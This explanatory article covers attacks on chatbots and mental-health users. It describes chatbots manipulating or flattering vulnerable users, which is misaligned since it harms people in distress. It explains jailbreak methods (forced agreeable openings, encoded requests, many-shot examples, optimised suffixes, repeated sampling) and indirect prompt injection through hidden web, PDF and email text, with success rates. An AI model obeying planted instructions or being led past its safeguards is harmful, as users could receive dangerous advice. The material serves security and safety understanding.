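# Attacks that make chatbots produce harmful output, and the risk to people who use chatbots for mental health support

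## What counts as an attack on a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies try to prevent their chatbots from producing certain kinds of output, such as directions for self-harm or agreement with a delusion. The measures they use, including training, instructions, filters and human review, are called safeguards.

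An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a chatbot act against the interests of its users or its operator, the company or person that runs it. Security researchers call whoever makes the attempt a threat actor. Discussions of attacks often fail to distinguish three situations: an outsider interferes with someone else's conversation, a user gets past the safeguards in their own conversation, or the chatbot produces something harmful without being attacked. The outsider is an attacker by any definition, but the user who gets past the safeguards is harder to classify, especially when they are in distress.

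### Who uses chatbots for mental health support

People have turned to chatbots for emotional support for as long as chatbots have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, did little more than pick a keyword out of what the user typed and turn it into a question. Its users still found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*). Some chatbots today are purpose-built, meaning that a company designed them for mental health support, often with extra safety rules. Far more people seem to use a general-purpose assistant that they already have.

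The same study's clinic data show a wide gap in use between general-purpose and purpose-built chatbots. In the six months to March 2026, 812 new outpatients at a university psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, answered a question about whether they had ever consulted a chatbot on mental health, and 245 (30.1%) had. Of the 241 who answered a question about which one, 150 named ChatGPT, 26 named Google's Gemini, and one named Honestly AI, the study's example of a purpose-built chatbot. The worldwide shares may differ from those at one German clinic. Patients already in therapy had used chatbots about as often as patients who had never had therapy. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful. The questionnaire let patients decide what counted as a crisis.

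Surveys are the only evidence of how many people outside clinics use chatbots for mental health support, and they disagree. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 24% to 48.7% of users. The range mixes different groups, since some of the surveys behind such figures sampled the general population in Germany and Britain, and others sampled Americans who already used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026. About half of American adults had used a chatbot at all, according to Pew polling cited in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), so Pew's one in ten is roughly a fifth of chatbot users, slightly below the review's range.

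The share of people who use chatbots for mental health support varies widely with their age and the wording of the survey. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) put it at one in five among Americans under 30. A survey of 507 adults for George Mason University asked more broadly about managing "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", and 53.6% said yes, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, according to Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought such help from it, but the share was almost half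 among those in severe psychological distress, which may be the most important figure for safety.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total. By September 2026 more than one billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the October 2025 share still held, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in any week. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the share is a year older than the user count and because, as OpenAI notes,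 a detector for something so rare must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful part of the real cases.

### One message, step by step

A man who has used a support app for some weeks might type, late one evening, that he is awake again and keeps going over his divorce. Before his message reaches the model, ordinary software places it inside a longer text.

That text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually cannot see. Here it might ask for a warm tone, forbid diagnoses and give the number of a crisis line. The software then adds notes from memory, which the chatbot stored in earlier conversations, such as that the man separated in spring, sleeps badly and is close to his brother. Next, the software searches a collection of documents and adds any relevant text, a step called retrieval. Tonight it finds a page from a leaflet on insomnia;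 in some products it might be a page from the open web. Then comes the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's replies, because the model retains nothing from one turn to the next. The new message goes last.

All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. The model handles the stream as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a probability for every possible next token:

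P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The model picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Everything earlier in the stream is to the right of the bar, with no separate slots for instructions and material to read. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved page. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on health systems, describes the resulting weakness, in which an attacker supplies input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data.

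An output filter, often a second model or a set of rules, then checks the draft reply. It can let the draft through, block it, or replace it with a safe completion, which is a supportive but limited answer. Real products divide this work among several safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training the model to refer users to crisis lines. The company also blocks images that depict self-harm and sends some conversations to human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to harm others.

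The reply appears on the phone, and the software may save a new note to memory. That note can carry parts of the reply into the chatbot's input the next day, along with anything an attacker inserted.

### Where attacks enter

In *Guardians of Trust*, Baidal, Derner and Oliver (2025) sort the risks of language models in mental health applications into four categories: data, models, users and context. They place attacks in the models category and divide them by when they happen. Training-time attacks alter the model before the man in the example opens the app, and inference-time attacks work through the text the model receives while he is using it. Goh and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, separating attacks before deployment from those after it.

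A jailbreak is input, in one message or built up over several, that gets a model to produce content its makers trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction although the legitimate user or operator did not give it. It can occur wherever outside text enters the input, and it is indirect when it arrives through a web page, a document or another outside source. Poisoning happens earlier, and corrupts the data a model learns from or the documents or memories it later consults. A poisoner may want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A hostile operator is someone who runs a chatbot and sets it to work against its own users.

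The division by time does not fit every case. A poisoned leaflet in the document collection causes harm at inference time without changing the model, though somebody may have planted it months before. A hostile operator does not need to break in, because operators write the system prompt, and Baidal and colleagues do not include hostile operators in their list of attacks.

Authors also differ on where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins. Goh and colleagues count a user's own command to disregard earlier instructions as direct prompt injection. They treat jailbreaking as a related but distinct technique that relies on role-play, hypothetical framing or disguised wording. For someone in distress, it probably matters more whether the attack comes from them or from someone else. A person who jailbreaks their own app knows they have tried to get around its rules, but a user whose app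 retrieves a page with a hidden instruction has no reason to suspect that the answer isn't the app's ordinary advice.

### Who could attack, and with what access

| Attacker | Access needed | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The chat window | New messages (jailbreak) |
| A stranger who can publish text | A page or document that the chatbot may retrieve, or that a developer may collect for training | Retrieved documents (indirect prompt injection, poisoning); training data (poisoning) |
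| Someone with the user's device | An unlocked phone or a password | Messages, conversation history, memory |
| A supplier | Control of a model, dataset or document collection that the operator takes from outside | The model or the retrieved documents (poisoning, backdoor) |
| An insider | Staff rights at the operator or a supplier | Any part those rights cover |
| The maker of the chatbot | Ownership | Every part, including the filter |

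A stranger who plants a web page needs the least access but has the least control over whom it reaches. The page reaches whoever asks a question that brings it up, and the stranger may never learn who that was. A partner or relative who has the man's phone can reach only him, but they already know his weak points and need no technical skill. Adding a false note to his memory file changes the text that the software will paste into his later conversations.

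Suppliers matter because, as Goh and colleagues point out, most health organisations adapt an existing model instead of building their own. The model often comes from a public site such as Hugging Face, where an attacker could offer a tampered copy that still scores normally on standard tests. An honest operator who uses that copy is deceived along with the users. The usual protections are much less effective against an insider or a hostile maker, because the attacker may also write the system prompt and set the filter.

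### Failures without an attacker

Suppose a chatbot advises a man to stop taking his antidepressant at once. This could happen without an attacker. The model may have invented a medical fact, which researchers call a hallucination, or it may have gone along with his complaints about the tablets. The second is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. But the same advice could also come from a planted web page, a tampered model, or an operator with a herbal remedy to sell. The man couldn't tell these causes apart from the visible chat. That would require the full input to the model, and perhaps the model's history as well. Goh and colleagues warn that investigators may mistake a defect planted before deployment for a live attack.

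Researchers and companies try to distinguish attacks from ordinary failures. Baidal and colleagues list misinformation, inconsistent answers, over-reliance and poor crisis management separately from attacks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one benchmark for jailbreak resistance and others for mental health and emotional reliance. Patients at the Essen clinic had experienced ordinary failures. One told Diel and colleagues that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before", and six mentioned inaccurate or invented answers.

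Another of those patients remarked that "the AI is easy to manipulate with targeted questioning". The same weakness in a model may lead to both failures and attacks. A chatbot's tendency to agree is a failure when it misleads a user who wanted the truth. Someone can also exploit that tendency to make the model give way, and this counts as an attack because the person intends the result.

Intent can be hard to establish, especially when the possible attacker is the chatbot's maker. Five of the papers in the scoping review by Diel and colleagues raise the possibility that chatbots manipulate or deceive their users, "via intentional programming or unintentional training". A lonely user gets the same messages whether the company knowingly set its chatbot to play on loneliness so that people keep typing, or the chatbot learned to do so because users rated flattering replies highly. The company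 is a hostile operator in the first case and has a faulty product in the second.

### Attack success rate

Researchers who test attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce output the study defines as a failure. Rates from two studies may not be comparable, even if both are calculated correctly.

Researchers may mean different things by success. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a multi-turn attack exploited the models' sycophancy and raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%. Success there meant that the model revealed its system prompt. This is a security problem because the prompt can help an attacker write a better attack, but the 86.2% figure doesn't measure how often a model would give dangerous advice to a suicidal person.

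Studies may also count attempts differently. If a request gets past a model's safeguards 5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A study that counts single tries would report 5%, while one that counts a request as successful if any of twenty tries works would report 64%. Real tries are not fully independent, so the second figure would differ somewhat, but the gap would usually remain large.

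The choice of test cases and judges matters just as much. OpenAI measured its October 2025 update in three ways on conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of responses that fell short dropped by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. In live traffic, the estimated drop was 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 39% fewer undesired responses. OpenAI had picked the difficult conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of verdicts, so for about a quarter of responses the result depended on who was judging. These tests measured ordinary failures rather than attacks, and they did not all use the same baseline, but the results of attack studies also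 depend on the choice of cases and judges.

In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) pooled success rates only where the studies had used comparable datasets, and their examples are collections of images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the program mislabels a picture, but there is no correct label against which to check a chatbot's reply to someone in distress.

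Finally, the chatbot that evaluators test may differ from the one people use. Transluce, a research organisation, published an evaluation in August 2026 that ran more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated clients, which are models playing people who seek help. It also obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their consumer apps differ from the API, the programming interface most evaluators use. A test through an API may use a different system prompt or none, lack the app's memory, and pass through a different filter. The rate of harmful output in the consumer app could therefore be higher or lower than the rate measured in the test.

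## How do jailbreaks get past a model's training?

A model refuses a request because training has made refusal the most probable reply to requests of that kind, but other replies remain possible. A jailbreak makes refusal less probable by changing the wording of the request or adding text around it, without changing the model itself.

### How developers train refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, some of it harmful, and by the end it will continue almost any text. Developers then show it requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such replies more likely. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or other models score them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely.

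The scores must discourage needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses too readily is of little use. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training scheme that does both. For a harmful question, the model earns a reward if its reply is safe. For a harmless question that looks suspicious, it can earn a further reward by answering instead of refusing. The model learns the boundary between the two kinds of question from many such cases. Even if its developers have a written policy, the model has only the tendencies that the scores produced.

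The probability that a model refuses a request depends on the exact wording, so attackers look for a wording the model is less likely to refuse. In a hypothetical case, a model might refuse a plainly worded request 99.9% of the time but a reworded version of the same request only 60% of the time.

### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why such wordings exist, and most later work starts from them.

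Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a message in which safety conflicts with the other two. In one attack the researchers studied, the message tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training has discouraged the model from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. It then predicts the next token from text that includes this opening. In ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic start, so the most probable continuation is an answer. A related attack forbids phrases that refusals usually contain, which makes the model less likely to begin a refusal.

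The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard computer encoding that makes a sentence look like random letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding during pretraining, but its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests written that way. The model answered many encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English.

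Wei and colleagues checked the first explanation by changing one part of an attack at a time. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. When they reversed the rules about wording, so that the message invited an apology, the attack failed on every request in the set. They then ran attacks built on both explanations against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from the companies' own safety testing and 317 new ones that neither model would answer when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' testing. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate. The companies have long since replaced both models, so the success rate describes only those older versions.

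The explanations have lasted better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and extends the second. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques used separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not stop jailbreaks, because the training itself rewards conflicting objectives and because a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Two years later, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on a hard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute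 attributes most of the differences between models to how much work companies put into defending them.

Changing parts of a prompt shows which parts matter, but not what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still not understood well enough. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied the internal activity of 13 openly available chat models, the long lists of numbers each model computes for every token. In each model, they found a single pattern in those numbers that largely controlled refusal. The models answered harmful requests when the researchers suppressed the pattern and refused harmless ones when they added it.

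In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, which fits the competing objectives explanation well. A request in an unfamiliar encoding might instead get through because it never sets off the harmfulness signal, though this is only a plausible reading of the two lines of work together. Both studies needed access to the models' weights, so their findings may not apply to the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.

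This research also helps explain why refusal is fragile in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from these models, and that whoever runs one can switch off any separate filter. The model's developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A small company that builds a support app on an open-weight model has to add whatever protection the model itself lacks.

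### Framing, disguise and long conversations

The simplest jailbreaks change the apparent purpose of a request by presenting it as part of a story, a lesson or a research project. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes research and educational framings as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. Most people who ask for help with a crime novel really are writing one, and a model that refused them all would score badly in training. The model also cannot check who is asking, and the same sentence could come from a novelist, a nurse on a crisis line or a person in danger.

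Cao and colleagues observe that an attacker can hide harmful intent in a request so well that even a strong model misses it, but that the intent often becomes clear once the model drafts a reply. Framing a request as fiction, for example, changes the question more than the answer, because dangerous directions are still dangerous when a character recites them. Cao and colleagues therefore built a defence in which the model summarises its intended answer and checks the summary before it replies.

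Disguised text works through mismatched generalisation. An attacker may encode the words, misspell them, replace them with synonyms, split them into fragments or translate the whole message. A disguise only works if the model can decode it, so a weak model may be safe simply because it can't. The same mismatch can exist between a model and its filter. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a highly capable system may be easier to attack if the attacker uses a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it can't interpret. Wei and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

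In a gradual escalation, the attacker starts with something innocent and moves towards the real request over many turns, so no single message has to look alarming. The model's earlier answers are part of its input. If it has cooperated ten times, the text so far resembles a conversation in which the assistant cooperates, and the eleventh request goes only slightly beyond the tenth.

Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models to compare single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several turns. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an increase of more than 54 percentage points. But attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often over several turns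 than with single messages. Switching on a reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by almost 45 percentage points. An operator chooses that setting, and users may never know whether it is on.

A conversation with someone in distress can follow the same pattern without any plan behind it. It may go on for hours and gradually become darker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested that model, describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can.

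In another family of attacks, the attacker starts with a long input made up of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. This exploits one of language models' most useful abilities, which is learning a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Here, the model learns from the examples to answer harmful questions. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues found that the attack had little effect with a handful of examples but a large effect with hundreds, and that its effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples. The attack became practical when developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once.

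### Attacks that software finds

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Software can now do much of the searching, and some of what it finds no person would have written. Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), had a program adjust a string of tokens attached to a harmful request. If x is the request, s the string and y an opening in which the model agrees to help, the program looks for the s that maximises

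log P(y | x, s)

Wei and colleagues' attack asked the model in plain words for an agreeable opening, whereas an optimised string directly raises the probability of one. The string usually looks like gibberish. Attackers need a model's weights to compute which changes to the string would help, but Zou and colleagues found that strings optimised on open models often worked on closed ones too. Such transfer was still a problem in September 2026, when a guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred straight to leading systems.

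A second language model can also search for a prompt that works, in which case the attacker only needs to be able to send messages and read replies. In PAIR, one of the best known methods, an attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. TAP organises the search as a tree, with several variants branching from each attempt. Cao and colleagues class both as model-aware attacks because the attempts adapt to one particular target. The prompts are readable, so a filter that looks for gibberish will miss them.

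These searches succeed because they need to find only one wording of a request that the model fails to refuse, while the defender needs the model to refuse every wording. The attacking model can use each reply to choose its next attempt. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced its own automated technique for generating jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

Developers use the same tools for defence. OpenAI uses the output of a family of attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, both to train its models to resist attacks and to test whether they do. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data.

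### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Because refusal has a probability, an attacker can simply try again. The earlier calculation for twenty tries is one case of a general formula. For n independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting a harmful answer at least once. To lower that chance to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of a single try to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

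Real tries are not independent, and this can make the attacker's overall chance of success higher or lower than the simple formula predicts. One reason is that some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over a set of requests, half of which succeed 2% of the time and half never. After 100 tries at each, the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of the requests instead of 63%. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, repeated tries don't help at all. For a given average, any such variation makes the formula overestimate the attacker's success over repeated tries.

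An attacker who learns from refusals, or who finds a weakness that carries over from one request to the next, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. But the chatbot's operator can also learn from the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute lists detecting and banning malicious users among companies' safeguards, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has flagged as high risk. An attacker on a flagged account may therefore be less likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first.

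Hughes and colleagues measured what repetition does in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They sent models the same request many times with small random changes to its form. After 10,000 tries per request, they had succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but the shape of the curve is still instructive. If A(N) is the share of requests that have given way after N tries, the measurements roughly followed

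−log A(N) ≈ a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tries shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Success therefore climbs more slowly than it would if all requests were equally hard and all tries independent, but it keeps climbing. An attacker can also fit the curve to a few hundred cheap tries and estimate what 10,000 would achieve.

OpenAI now includes repeated attacks in its own testing. In its multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much stricter standard than an average over single attempts, and the repeated attempts are closer to what a determined person would do. Astra did better on these tests than earlier OpenAI models, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

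### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

In May 2024, British government testers found that leading chatbots were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreak attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The testers, now called the UK AI Security Institute, have since measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known attack worked on the first system, but the experts had to invent a new one for the second.

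The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time it published those figures, which cover models released up to October 2025. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute later found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

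In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a broader comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

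FAR.AI's result for the two strongest models is consistent with the institute's record of breaking every system it tested. FAR.AI combined known techniques into about 1,500 attacks and did not adjust them after each refusal, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. The institute's experts spend hours on one system and invent new attacks when old ones fail. FAR.AI found that expert guidance produced ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The $14,000 is best read as a lower limit on what an unskilled attacker with this toolkit would have to spend, and a skilled one might need less.

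OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference between generations in such tests comes from how OpenAI builds them. The system card describes a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the older models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI also ran the card's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the product, so the real service should be harder to break than the scores suggest.

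OpenAI found that the two models in its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were less resistant to jailbreaks than their predecessors, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse before releasing them in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with reporting this plainly and judges that the change partly mitigated the problem.

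SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals can vary before a launch. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, examined several variants of the same underlying model. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of the tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have blocked those requests even if the early variant had been released. An app that used such a model without the filters would have had little protection against them.

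Nearly all of these figures concern weapons and hacking, where companies have concentrated their effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful categories. The institute attributes part of this gap to filters that companies design for a single category. It says categories with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter turns away few legitimate users. A strict filter on suicide and self-harm could turn away many legitimate users, since many people who raise these subjects with a chatbot are asking for help. The institute also found uneven coverage within single categories, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

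## How can an outsider plant text in someone else's conversation?

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot types the attack, but with prompt injection someone else can supply it while the user asks an app an ordinary question about insomnia.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Database programmers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly thirty years. A clinic's website might have a box for searching its leaflets. When a visitor types "sleep", the program behind the box pastes that word into a command to find leaflets on that topic. The command is written in SQL, a language for querying databases. If a visitor instead types punctuation that ends the command early, followed by a second command, the database will run both. This attack, called SQL injection, has let outsiders copy or alter whole databases.

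The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database works out which operation to perform. The visitor's words arrive separately and can only fill the gap, so they can't change the operation. A language model can't be protected this way, because it receives its instructions and the material it is given to read in a single stream of tokens.

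In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In the agency's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explained that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C objected that markers, training and scans for suspicious text all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not make. It is therefore "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

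David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. If an operator can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

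### How far training has reduced the problem

The companies that build the models have said much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an article about its AI browser, compared injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The security company Tenable, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), expected no systematic fix in the near future. Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser as a significant improvement that "still represents meaningful risk".

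Models have become much more resistant since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in July 2026 no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

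OpenAI gives two very different figures for GPT-6 Astra. In the company's own automated test, the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Repetition explains only part of the difference, because if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.1% of the time. The rest presumably comes from the choice of attacks, since Gray Swan drew its set from public competitions in which people try to defeat current models.

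Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", commented in June on a case where 6,000 attempted attacks had failed. He accepted that training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

Nearly all these tests concern actions, such as stealing data, deleting files or making a payment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides an attack into a source, the attacker's way in, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI guards the sinks. For instance, if ChatGPT is about to send something from a conversation to an outside address, the software can block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. But an attack on someone who wants emotional support may need no sink of this kind, because the harmful outcome could be a paragraph of bad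 advice, which reaches the user in the same way as good advice. The low success rates are encouraging, but they do not measure how often a leading model would pass on planted bad advice.

### Web pages, documents and pictures

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, showing that instructions in web content and emails could take over applications that read them. In one demonstration, they put a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It made a GPT-4 search application look up a particular string, which led to a second set of instructions, so the visible part of such an attack can be very small. In another demonstration, they hid the instructions by encoding them, and the model decoded and followed them. Wei and colleagues used the same encoding as a jailbreak, but in their experiments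 the user had to type it.

An attacker can also make the planted text invisible to people. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions hidden in or added to it. Four reached the model as ordinary text. Software that extracts text from a page usually ignores styling, so white words on a white background are extracted like any others. A person opening the page would see that the bin subscription cost £52. The model received the same price, followed a few lines later by an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

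Current assistants sometimes act on planted text even when they notice something odd. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software could read. Both assistants noticed that the document was peculiar but solved the sixth problem anyway. They may have done so because an extra algebra problem is harmless and gave them no reason to refuse. A line added to a leaflet to recommend a particular supplement might look equally innocent.

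People have begun to use the method outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, found emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught. These attackers wanted money or an advantage in court, but they planted text in the kinds of material that a support chatbot might also read.

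Crude commands are becoming less common. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the techniques fraudsters use on people. Its example is a 2025 email that looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting, but lists tasks for the assistant and says it has authority to carry them out. The email worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

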